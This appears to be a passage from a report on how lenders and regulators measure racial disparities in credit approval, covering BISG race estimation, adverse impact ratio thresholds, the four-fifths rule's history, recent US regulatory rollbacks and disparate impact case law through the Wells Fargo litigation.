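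Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, matched about 12,000 small-business loan applicants on the online marketplace Lendio to LinkedIn profiles and classified their race from their photographs. The approval gap between Black and other applicants was 2.3 percentage points when race was classified from photographs and 1.3 points when it was estimated with BISG. Classification from photographs is also imperfect, but on a separate set of loans with self-reported race, it agreed with borrowers' own answers much better than BISG did (a correlation of 0.87, against 0.52).

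The errors also varied with income and education. BISG tended to mislabel people as Black in poorer areas and to miss Black borrowers in better-off ones. Greenwald and colleagues conclude that a lender can narrow its measured gap by approving more people whose names and addresses give them a high BISG probability of being Black, including people who aren't Black, while the gap between Black and white applicants with the same BISG probability stays as wide as before.

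Better statistics help in some settings. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, by researchers at the software company Stratyfy, used partly simulated data from 2023 Los Angeles mortgages. With the usual weighting, the typical error in the Black–white AIR was 10.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference between a pass mark of 0.80 and one of 0.90. A regression that estimated race from surnames alone and adjusted the starting probabilities for income reduced the error to 2.2 points.

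The regression works if, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to approval. Leaving out the address makes that assumption more plausible but the estimate noisier. A related correction, BIRDiE, keeps the address and assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested BIRDiE on voter records and found that it overstated racial gaps in outcomes tied to geography, such as living in an above-median-income area. Loan approvals also depend on income, so a lender shouldn't assume that BIRDiE will estimate racial gaps in approvals accurately.

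Names and addresses don't determine the size of a gap without some such assumption. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data. In the two-neighborhood example, the lender knows that it approved 708 of the 1,000 West Side applicants and that 800 of the 1,000 are Black, so anywhere from 508 to 708 of those approvals could have gone to Black applicants. On the East Side the range is 12 to 200. The AIR could therefore be as low as 0.52 or as high as 1.48.

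Those extreme cases are both unlikely. But when Kallus and colleagues did the same for real mortgage applicants, using county and income to predict race, the ranges were wide and they could not rule out a gap of zero. Adding surnames would narrow the ranges. Their work gives lenders a good reason to report a range next to the AIR, but not to stop measuring.

### The Ally settlement

The largest public fight over BISG concerned car loans. Ally, one of the biggest US car lenders, bought loans from more than 12,000 dealers. Its model set a minimum interest rate for each borrower, and the dealer could add up to 2.5 percentage points and share in the extra interest. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) found that Black borrowers paid about 0.29 points more in markup than similar white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 more. About 100,000 Black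 borrowers each paid over $300 in extra interest over the life of the loan as a result. American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry* reported that Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The loan files contained no race data, so the CFPB and the Justice Department put BISG probabilities directly into their statistical models. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee attacked the method in *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a report the committee never formally adopted. They relied partly on a Charles River Associates study commissioned by a lenders' trade group, according to FI Showroom's *House Committee Report Takes Aim at CFPB’s Proxy Methodology* (2015). Researchers had also found that BISG tended to exaggerate disparities when they tested it on mortgage data with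 self-reported race.

Whether it did so at Ally depends on why markups differed. If dealers charged Black customers more than white customers at the same dealership, the CFPB's approach could measure the gap well. If dealers in mostly Black areas charged all their customers more, the regression would attribute a difference between places to race, as in the 0.80 row above. *Principled Frequentist Estimation* describes a simulation of this pattern, in which the regression measured a fee correctly when the fee depended on race but was materially off when it depended on neighborhood income. The critics had good grounds to doubt the exact figure of 0.29, but much weaker grounds for thinking there was no gap, since proxies can also hide one. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared proxy labels with self-reported race in North Carolina car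 insurance data and found that regressions could understate or overstate disparities.

A 75 percent probability of group membership is fine for estimating an average over 800,000 loans, but it is harder to defend as a basis for sending a check to a particular borrower. Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB’s Auto-Lending Policies* (2016) reported that in January 2016 the committee's chairman called for Ally's payments to stop until someone had verified who was eligible.

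The settlement also created a fairness control. The CFPB required Ally to use the same method to test each dealer's prices every quarter and its own whole portfolio every year. Ally had to repay borrowers if the portfolio gap was statistically significant and reached an agreed target. Any error in BISG would carry over into Ally's future passes and failures.

### Groups with no usable estimate

BISG rarely identifies Native American and multiracial people correctly. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, 248 applicants had reported being Native American. With an 80 percent cutoff, BISG labels six people as Native American, only one of whom had reported it, and three as multiracial, all wrongly. Relman Colfax therefore left both groups out of its disparate impact tests of Upstart, so the results don't show whether Upstart would pass for either group.

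Lenders can test age directly because they have dates of birth. They usually estimate sex from first names, as Relman Colfax did with an 80 percent cutoff. BISG has no category for religion or disability. It also puts all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders into one group, so a lender could approve Chinese American applicants often and Hmong applicants rarely, and the test would not show it.

### People the lender never counts

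A test of the model leaves out people whom an eligibility rule has already turned away, and the AIRs of the two stages multiply. If a minimum-income rule has an AIR of 0.92 and the model that follows it also has an AIR of 0.92, each passes a 0.90 threshold, but the AIR over everyone who applied is 0.85. A lender can avoid this by including all applicants in the test, provided it keeps records of the people it turned away early.

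The test misses people who never applied. Suppose a town has 10,000 Black and 10,000 white adults with equally good credit, and a lender mails offers to 1,000 of the Black adults and 4,000 of the white adults. If a tenth of the recipients in each group apply and the lender approves 60 percent of each group's applicants, it makes 60 loans to Black borrowers and 240 to white borrowers. Its adverse impact ratio (AIR) is still 1, because the approval rates are equal. To detect this disparity, the lender would have to compare its mailing list or its applicants with the people who live in its market. Relman Colfax did not analyze Upstart's marketing, which was outside its assignment.

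### The loans nobody made

A lender almost never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a bad model can go uncorrected. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 15 percent.

| | Applicants | Predicted default rate | True default rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 400 white, 300 Black | 8% | 8% | Approved |
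| Short credit history | 100 white, 200 Black | 25% | 9% | Refused |

The model is badly wrong about people with short credit histories, perhaps because the few in its training data had borrowed during a recession. The lender approves 80 percent of white and 60 percent of Black applicants, for an AIR of 0.75. To investigate the gap, it checks the model against repayment records and finds that 56 of its 700 borrowers defaulted, exactly the 8 percent the model predicted. This check leaves out the 300 people the lender refused, 273 of whom would have repaid, so it makes the model look accurate and the gap look justified. Approving everyone would have brought the AIR to 1.

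Retraining on the new loans doesn't help, because none went to people with short histories. Searching for a fairer model doesn't help either, because any model that approves these people will look riskier on the old data.

Lenders try to fill the gap with "reject inference", which means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. In its simplest form, the lender uses the existing model to predict their outcomes and adds the predictions to the training data. This is circular, and here it would add 300 people with a predicted default rate of 25 percent. A better version uses credit bureau records to see how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. It works only for people who got another loan. They may be the safer applicants, and they may have borrowed a different amount at a different price.

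The cleanest solution is to approve a small random sample of the refused applicants. If the lender approved 30 of the 300, its model would predict seven or eight defaults, while the true rate would produce about three. If the model were right, three or fewer defaults would occur less than 4 percent of the time, so even this small trial could give good evidence that the model overestimates their risk.

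But the lender may have to wait years for the results, and it pays for every default. Borrowers also end up with damaged credit if the model was right about them. A lender is therefore likely to limit the trial to people just below its cutoff, so it would learn nothing about those further down. Thirty loans are also too few to compare groups, as about 20 would go to Black borrowers and 10 to white borrowers.

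### When there are too few applicants

The AIR has the same weakness in small samples. In the earlier example, the lender approved 48 of 80 white applicants and 10 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.83. One more approval for a Black applicant would have raised the ratio to 0.92, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.75, so a single decision can move the lender across either common pass mark. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how uncertain the ratio is.

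```
SE of ln(AIR) = sqrt( (1 - p)/(Np × p) + (1 - c)/(Nc × c) )
              = sqrt( 0.5/10 + 0.4/48 )
              = 0.24

interval = 0.83 × exp( ±1.96 × 0.24 )
         = 0.52 to 1.34

p, c   = approval rates of the protected and comparison groups
Np, Nc = number of applicants in each group
```

The lender might be approving Black applicants half as often as white applicants, or a third more often. With the same approval rates and the same mix of applicants, it would need about 760 Black and 3,000 white applicants before the interval fell entirely below 0.90. It would need more if it had to estimate applicants' race with BISG instead of knowing it.

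A small lender can combine several quarters to get enough applicants, but it then learns about problems later and may mix decisions from different versions of its model. Some groups stay small even in very large samples. The CFPB's final mortgage sample included 190,435 people, all with a reported race, but only 248 were Native American. If lenders had approved half of those 248 and 60 percent of the white applicants, the ratio of approval rates would have been 0.83, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.94.

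## Which thresholds do lenders and regulators use?

The interval in the last example, 0.74 to 0.94, contains the two most common pass marks in US lending, 0.80 and 0.90. The 0.80 mark comes from employment law, where a California panel chose it as a compromise, and 0.90 is a stricter version.

### Where the four-fifths rule came from

*Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces the four-fifths rule to a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971 to advise it on the tests employers used to select workers. The commission published its guidelines for employers in October 1972.

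Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no official reason for choosing 80 percent, only an anecdotal account of the panel's discussions. In that account, one camp wanted 70 percent and another wanted 90, so the panel settled on 80. There was also support for starting with a test of statistical significance, but the commission's consultants, who had to enforce the guidelines, had no practical way to run one. The panel therefore put the ratio first, and an employer that cleared 80 percent needed no further statistical testing.

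The federal government adopted the idea within a few years. A 1974 memo from the office that oversaw federal contractors used the ratio as a trigger for closer scrutiny. In 1978 four agencies that had been giving employers different guidance about tests issued joint guidelines. Under these guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Employers below that line had to show that their tests were valid for the job, which was technical and expensive, but those above it usually didn't.

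The agencies needed a way to decide which cases to focus on. Watkins and Chen cite a 1978 interview with Eleanor Holmes Norton, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) when it faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. In the questions and answers that followed the guidelines, the agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition". They also said that a smaller gap could count if it was statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one might not count if the numbers were small or the employer had recruited unusually widely.

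The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its own rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House, for review, its plan to withdraw them, and the National Law Review reported a projected effective date of January 2027. Withdrawal won't automatically change lenders' pass marks, because the guidelines never applied to credit.

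### How the rule got into lending

Watkins and Chen point out that the main federal regulations on fair lending and mortgage data, Regulation B and Regulation C, don't mention the four-fifths rule in connection with disparate impact. Lenders borrowed the adverse impact ratio (AIR) from employment cases, along with its four-fifths cutoff.

In 2015, Michael Feldman and other computer scientists proposed that a dataset "has disparate impact" if the ratio is 0.80 or less, whatever the decision is about. Developers later built versions of that definition into popular fairness toolkits, which spread the cutoff further.

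In 1978 the agencies treated a low ratio as evidence that would generally justify a closer look, while Feldman and colleagues defined disparate impact as a low ratio. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, but lenders usually compare with white applicants.

Suppose a lender approves 66 percent of Asian applicants, 60 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants is 0.83 when measured against white applicants, which passes a 0.80 threshold, but 0.76 when measured against Asian applicants, which fails. The choice of comparison group could matter in real tests. At Upstart, Relman Colfax measured racial gaps against white applicants and found that Asian and Pacific Islander applicants had favorable approval ratios.

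### The case against building models to hit a number

An investigator applies the four-fifths rule to decisions that have already been made, but a developer can change the model, the cutoff score or the test data until the ratio reaches four-fifths. Raghavan and Kim base their objection to the rule on this difference in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. They write mainly about hiring, but they note that vendors of consumer finance models also cite the rule as a measure of legal compliance.

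In a common procedure, a firm tests its model, removes the inputs that contribute most to the gap, rebuilds the model and repeats until it passes. The firm may be acting in good faith, but some versions will pass by luck. Suppose a lender has 2,000 Black and 8,000 white applicants in its test data, and its model's true adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.88. Chance typically moves the measured ratio by about 0.02 in either direction, so the model has roughly a 16 percent chance of meeting a 0.90 threshold. If the lender tests ten versions with the same true AIR, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 82 percent.

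The result also depends on the data. A model that gives equal approval rates in New York City may not do so in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. A firm that worries about its result can add more well-qualified members of the protected group to the test data, which improves the ratio and does nothing for real applicants. It can also test on fewer people, so that the gap is no longer statistically significant. (A lender that repeats the test on everyone who applies, as in the quarterly control described earlier, has much less room for this.)

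The ratio test is stricter for selective lenders. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that accepts 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants with one that accepts 90 percent and 73 percent. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so only the selective process fails. If Black applicants were accepted at the white rate, the selective process would accept 5 more of every 1,000 Black applicants and the lenient one 170 more, so it isn't obvious that the selective process is the bigger problem.

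An approval ratio also doesn't measure how well a model predicts repayment, so a model that approved people at random would pass. A lender could raise a low AIR by approving extra Black applicants almost at random, and some of them would end up with debts they couldn't repay.

Raghavan and Kim think approval ratios and significance tests are a reasonable first check, as long as nobody applies them mechanically. Approval ratios need no repayment data, so biased repayment records don't distort them. If a lender's collectors had been quicker to declare Black borrowers in default, a calibration test would rely on those records, but the approval ratio would still show the gap in approval rates. Pressure to narrow that gap can also lead a firm to an equally accurate model that it wouldn't otherwise have looked for.

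On this view, the threshold only decides where to look harder, which is how Relman Colfax used it.

Using a threshold only to trigger further review helps protect fair models that fail it. It does less to catch problems in models that pass, because a pass usually ends the review. Under Relman Colfax's method, a lender with an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.91 would not search for an alternative, even if an equally accurate model with an AIR of 0.98 existed. The California panel had to save its consultants' time, but a lender with an automated model can often test alternatives with little effort.

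Another reason Relman Colfax kept a threshold is that an alternative model may be fairer to one group but slightly less fair to another. In its example, the alternative raises the adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers it for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the lender might have to reject the alternative because of the drop for women. With a threshold of 0.90, that drop doesn't count against it. A sensible lender could therefore search for fairer models whether or not its current model passes, and use the threshold only to choose among the models it finds.

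### 0.90, 0.30 and 0.05

Relman Colfax published the cutoffs it used at Upstart. A gap triggered a search only if it met both conditions on a line.

```
approvals:  AIR < 0.90   and   z > 2
prices:     SMD > 0.30   and   p ≤ 0.05
```

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, and a z of 2 corresponds to a p-value of just under 0.05. Requiring a minimum gap size as well as significance prevents many false alarms. A lender that tests five groups every quarter runs 20 tests a year. Even if it treated every group equally, it would have about a 37 percent chance of at least one unfavorable z above 2.

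Relman Colfax wrote that, in its experience, many financial institutions use 0.90 and 0.30 in their internal analyses. The firm worked with a statistician who specializes in measuring discrimination in financial services, so it was well placed to know. But this is one firm's impression, and lenders rarely publish their cutoffs.

The firm gave two reasons for choosing 0.90 over 0.80. First, a lender can change an automated model's inputs, predict the effect on defaults and measure the new gap, all with some precision. An employer that replaces an interview or a written test has a much harder time knowing whether the replacement works, so it makes sense to require a larger gap before asking it to try one. Second, a stricter threshold prompts more searches for alternatives.

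Relman Colfax gave no comparable argument for 0.30, which is a much looser standard. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the protected group's average is 0.30 standard deviations lower, exactly at the limit, the AIR depends on the lender's approval rate.

| Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
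| 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 71% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.93 |

At a 60 percent approval rate, a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.30 is about equivalent to the four-fifths rule, which is an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.80. An AIR of 0.90 would correspond to an SMD of about 0.15. A score with an SMD of 0.30 will therefore fail a 0.90 AIR threshold unless the lender approves at least about 84 percent of the comparison group.

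In the Upstart results, Black applicants had worse predicted default risk and interest rates than white applicants, but neither gap exceeded the 0.30 cutoff. Their approval ratio, however, was below the 0.90 cutoff. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90 and was not flagged. The different cutoffs may partly explain why the results for Black applicants were flagged on approvals but not on scores or prices. A lender that tested only scores and prices would have reported a pass.

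### What 35 practitioners described

The interview study by Black and colleagues gives a wider view of what lenders do. The researchers contacted more than 100 people and interviewed 35, from dozens of organizations. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for third parties such as vendors, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators. After a pilot with six people, they wrote separate questions for each role, and interviews lasted up to an hour. One researcher coded each transcript, another checked the interpretation, and the team grouped about 1,200 codes into themes.

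The sample includes nobody from smaller financial institutions and no state regulators. Black and colleagues also warn that interviewees may have described their work selectively because the subject is legally sensitive. The interviews took place before the CFPB finalized its rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, so they reflect how lenders worked under stronger federal supervision than they have now.

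Lenders rate each model by risk before deciding how deeply to test it, but a rating doesn't always lead to a test. A lawyer in one bank's fair lending department said the bank generally saw little value in statistical tests of a model whose inputs were ordinary credit data or the usual application questions, even when the model used some AI techniques. The bank was confident that it could justify such a model as common practice, and wasn't sure what it would change. Conventional inputs can produce large gaps between groups, so this approach would exempt some of the models most in need of a test.

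Lenders that did test used different metrics and different thresholds for further analysis. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator had probably never seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in exactly the same way. Institutions differed especially in how much accuracy they would give up for a fairer model. Black and colleagues don't list the AIR cutoffs, so their study can't confirm Relman Colfax's impression that 0.90 is common.

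Lenders also differed in who could see the result. At many, only the fair lending team had access to demographic data, because lawyers worried that a modeler who used race during development might be committing disparate treatment. One engineer described modelers who were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the analysis it had failed. Another lender gave its modelers an automatic bias estimator but limited how many times they could run it, because its lawyer feared that someone could run 150 versions and infer the demographic data. The limit also reduces the chance that a model passes by luck.

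The engineers had to satisfy the test for many groups at once. One described the task as a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographics. Closing the gap for one group could create a gap for another.

Examinations were the main reason lenders tested for bias. Bank regulators can send examiners to a lender without any complaint or suspicion, and can turn an unresolved problem into an enforcement case, whereas the EEOC mostly waits for a worker to complain. Fair lending teams also used other companies' settlements to argue internally for better work. One interviewee who knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and didn't expect any unless the law required it.

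These people's jobs depend on regulation, so they may overrate it. But the comparison with insurance supports their view, and so does how lenders came to estimate race. After the CFPB published its 2014 paper on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the method became a common choice, even though companies were nervous about collecting race data. Regulators published nothing so specific on metrics and thresholds, and practices there continued to vary.

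Black and colleagues see advantages and disadvantages in that freedom. Some engineers used it to try better methods, which a fixed list from regulators might have ruled out. Some lenders did as little as possible and concentrated on writing memos to justify the gaps they had found. Discretion can also disappear with a change of government, as it did soon afterward.

### What regulators put in writing

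No US credit regulator has published a numerical pass mark for a lending model. Relman Colfax wrote in 2021 that the agencies had not mandated precise methods for testing credit models, and a lawyer told Black and colleagues that there were "still no metrics".

Until August 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, told its examiners to look for disparate impact, described as a neutral policy that "disproportionately excludes or burdens" people on a prohibited basis, as quoted in Husch Blackwell's *FDIC Removes Disparate Impact Theory from Compliance Exam Manual*. The FDIC's examination manual didn't define "disproportionately" with a ratio. According to FindKnowDo's *FDIC Removes Disparate Impact from Fair Lending Reviews*, examiners assessed disparate impact, overt evidence of disparate treatment, and comparative evidence of disparate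 treatment, meaning signs that a lender treated similar applicants differently.

Regulation B was no more exact. The wording that had stood since 1977, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, referred to an "effects test" that Congress had intended.

A vague standard has some advantages for a regulator. If the FDIC had published a threshold of 0.80, a lender at 0.81 could have used it to justify looking no further. But without a number, a small lender can't easily tell whether its gap will concern an examiner, and a lender reluctant to act can defend almost any cutoff as reasonable. Courts don't set a number either, and they disagree about whether a gap has to be practically significant.

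Regulators have since removed most of this text. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in *Fair Lending*, dated July 14, 2025, that it had told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact. The FDIC followed in August and the National Credit Union Administration in September, according to a letter to the three agencies published by the Senate Banking Committee. The Federal Reserve had not made a similar announcement when Alix published *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*. The CFPB's rule removing the effects test from Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

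If lenders tested mainly because of examinations, they will probably test less. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects outside housing, in credit cards, personal loans and car loans. Lenders have to estimate race for these loans, so their tests were already the least certain. Alix argues that dropping the work altogether could be a long-term mistake for banks.

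### Numbers outside US credit rules

Regulators in other fields and countries have been more willing to consider a numeric threshold. The closest example to a US lending test is in Colorado, where a 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft testing rule for life insurers. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approval rates after adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. It would have to investigate its data further if a group's approval rate was lower than the white rate by a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points. For prices, the threshold was a 5 percent difference in the premium per $1,000 of coverage.

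A threshold based on the gap in percentage points is easier for selective companies to pass, while one based on a ratio is easier for lenient companies. Ignoring the adjustments, Raghavan and Kim's selective process, with rates of 2 percent and 1.5 percent, would pass Colorado's draft test and fail the four-fifths rule. Their lenient process, with rates of 90 percent and 73 percent, would fail Colorado's test and pass the four-fifths rule. The two kinds of threshold match only at particular approval rates. For example, a five-point gap is equivalent to an AIR of 0.90 if the comparison group's approval rate is 50 percent, and to 0.80 if it is 25 percent.

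The Justice Department accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of using algorithms that showed housing ads to some groups more than others. Under their 2022 settlement, Meta built a system that compares the people eligible to see an ad with the people who saw it. If women made up 50 percent of the eligible audience and 58 percent of the actual audience, the variance would be 8 percent.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed that, by the end of that year, the variance would be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0 percent when measured by estimated race and ethnicity. The targets therefore allow larger variances on up to 19 percent of the ads. They also address the kind of marketing gap described earlier, which an approval ratio misses.

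Singapore's fairness assessment method lets each lender set its own threshold. Veritas, an industry project led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (the country's central bank and financial regulator), published the method in 2021 with credit scoring as a worked example. The lender identifies the groups at risk, chooses a metric that fits its aims and justifies how large a gap it will accept. The project's software lets the user enter a percentage, such as 80, and applies it to the chosen metric.

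A lender can therefore pass or fail the same 80 percent threshold depending on which approval rates are compared. In the earlier example, the lender approved 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, for an AIR of 0.75, which fails. But it approved 90 percent of the good payers in group A and 77 percent of those in group B, a ratio of 0.86, which passes.

The European Union's AI Act sets no fairness threshold. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers of these high-risk systems must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to address those biases. The EU left the technical detail to European standards bodies, whose program includes a standard on managing bias. The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025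 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

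## When does a gap in approval rates break the law?

None of these pass marks binds an American judge. A borrower can lose a lawsuit even when the approval ratio is far below 0.80, and one federal appeals court has accepted a gap equivalent to a ratio of 0.99 as large enough to support a claim. The legal rules come mostly from employment lawsuits. Judges later extended them to housing and, with much less explanation, to credit.

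### From a power plant to housing credits

Duke Power had openly kept its Black employees at a North Carolina plant in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. It required a high school diploma for the other departments. In 1965, on the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new hires. By 1960, about 34 percent of white men in the state and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school, so the Black rate was 0.35 times the white rate. On a similar set of tests, 58 percent of white people and 6 percent of Black people had passed, a ratio of 0.10.

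In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the Black employees without finding that the company had meant to discriminate. An employer whose requirements excluded Black workers had to show that the requirements were related to the job. Duke Power couldn't, because white employees without diplomas had continued to do the work well.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a written test that the state used as the first stage of promotion for its employees. Of the Black candidates, 54 percent passed, compared with 80 percent of the white candidates. The state then promoted enough of the remaining Black candidates to give them the higher promotion rate overall. The Court held 5 to 4 that this final result didn't excuse the test. If judges apply the same reasoning to credit, a lender with a good adverse impact ratio (AIR) on its final decisions could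 still have to defend an income rule that rejects Black applicants at a higher rate at the start.

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended disparate impact claims to discretionary decisions. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' opinions. Four justices also said that the employee has to identify the particular practice responsible and offer statistics strong enough to suggest that it caused the gap. They refused to set a numerical standard and called the four-fifths rule only a rule of thumb.

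The Supreme Court made the requirement to show a cause much stricter in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). The Texas agency gave federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. It had approved credits for 49.7 percent of the proposed units in areas where under 10 percent of residents were white, and for 37.4 percent in areas where at least 90 percent were. A Dallas nonprofit argued that this kept poor Black families out of white suburbs. The Court held, 5 to 4, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it also required "robust causality", meaning that a plaintiff could not rely on the gap alone and had to identify a policy that caused it. The nonprofit lost in 2016, when the trial judge found that it had challenged the agency's general use of discretion instead of a specific policy.

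A lender can often test directly what caused a gap in approval rates. In this report's first example, a minimum-income rule came before the model, and the overall ratio was 0.78. The lender could rerun the applications without the rule. If the model still approved both groups at the same rate, the ratio would rise to 1, which would show that the rule had caused the whole gap. A rejected applicant can't run this test without the lender's model and data.

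### Whether a small gap counts

Appeals courts disagree about whether a gap that is too large to be chance must also be large enough to matter.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, considered the size of the gap in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991). Of 508 white police officers who took a written promotion exam, 455 passed (90 percent), as did 50 of 64 Black officers (78 percent). The ratio of the pass rates was 0.87, and the gap was 2.68 standard deviations, above the usual cutoff of 2. But the gap would not have been statistically significant if two more Black officers had passed, so the court threw out the claim about the exam. It let the officers pursue a claim about the whole promotion process, in which Black candidates were promoted about half as often as white candidates.

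The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts and nearby states, took the opposite view in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs. Over eight years about 1.3 percent of the tests on Black officers came back positive, compared with 0.3 percent for white officers. The ratio of pass rates was therefore 0.99, which would satisfy any pass mark a lender uses, although Black officers failed more than four times as often. The court held that statistical significance was enough to show a disparate impact. It thought nobody had offered a workable definition of practical significance, and that the later stages of a case would weed out trivial claims. (When the case came back in 2016, the court agreed that the test served the department's needs, but it left open whether a less discriminatory way of testing was available.)

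Other courts have also split. In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), the Sixth Circuit accepted statistical evidence against a police promotion test even though the pass rates met the four-fifths rule. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), the Tenth Circuit rejected an age discrimination claim over hiring by the buyer of a Boeing division. The shortfall of older workers was statistically significant, but tiny compared with the thousands of workers the buyer hired.

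*Southwest Fair Housing Council v. Maricopa Domestic Water Improvement District* (2021), the Ninth Circuit's leading housing case, is less decisive on this point. An Arizona utility charged new customers in public housing a $180 deposit when others paid $55. The court's test requires a "significant, adverse, and disproportionate" effect, which leaves room for a judge to consider how much the gap matters. But the utility won mainly because it had a real interest in avoiding unpaid bills and the plaintiffs didn't show that another policy would have worked as well.

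The table applies the two approaches to three invented lenders, each with four white applicants for every Black applicant. The lender's own control fails a model only if the AIR is below 0.80 and z is above 2.

| | 10,000 applicants | 100,000 applicants | 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black approval rates | 60% and 50% | 60% and 58.8% | 60% and 40% |
| AIR | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| z | 8.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
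| Lender's control | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| *Jones* approach | Gap counts | Gap counts | Probably doesn't count |
| *Waisome* approach | Gap probably counts | Gap probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |

The lender with 10,000 applicants is the most likely to misread its result. It passes with an AIR of 0.80, but a court that looks for practical significance could easily find it in this gap. In *Waisome*, two more passing scores would have made the gap statistically insignificant, while this lender would have to approve about 150 more Black applicants to reach that point. An AIR of 0.80 offers little legal protection to any lender with thousands of applicants.

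Showing a gap in approval rates is only the first of the three steps in a disparate impact claim. A lender with an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.70 may win if its model predicts repayment well, while a lender with an AIR of 0.85 may lose if its gap comes from a rule that serves no purpose.

### The case over Wells Fargo's underwriting

For decades the main appeals decision on disparate impact in credit was *Miller v. American Express* (1982), which concerned one charge card and involved no approval rates. American Express cancelled Virginia Miller's supplementary card when her husband died, under a policy of cancelling such cards automatically when the main cardholder died. The Ninth Circuit ruled for her and said that people suing under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act could use either disparate treatment or disparate impact.

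The litigation over Wells Fargo's mortgages is the closest thing to a test of a modern scoring system. It followed a 2022 Bloomberg report that Wells Fargo was the only big bank to reject a majority of the Black homeowners who applied to refinance in 2020. *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision* (Levitt, Donnan and Choi, 2024) puts the proposed class at at least 119,100 people.

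*Order re Class Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the bank's central automated system unusually clearly. Eight Black and Latino applicants alleged that this system, which they called CORE/ECS, led the bank to turn down minority applicants more often, delay their applications and offer them worse terms. They sued under both federal lending statutes, a federal civil rights law and two California laws.

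According to the bank, these were separate tools. CORE guided an application through the process and displayed information. A program called the Risk Engine applied tens of thousands of business rules, such as a minimum credit score of 700 for certain large loans. The part that assigned each applicant to a credit risk class had 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes. ECS (Enhanced Credit Score) was a pair of scorecards simple enough to calculate by hand. The plaintiffs didn't dispute that human underwriters made the final decision.

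The plaintiffs' expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, used a regression to compare applicants with similar underwriting factors and found a significant gap in approvals that favored white applicants. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, largely accepted the calculation, but said that an average gap against minority applicants will almost always appear and that only a review of individual files could show whether the bank had refused someone improperly.

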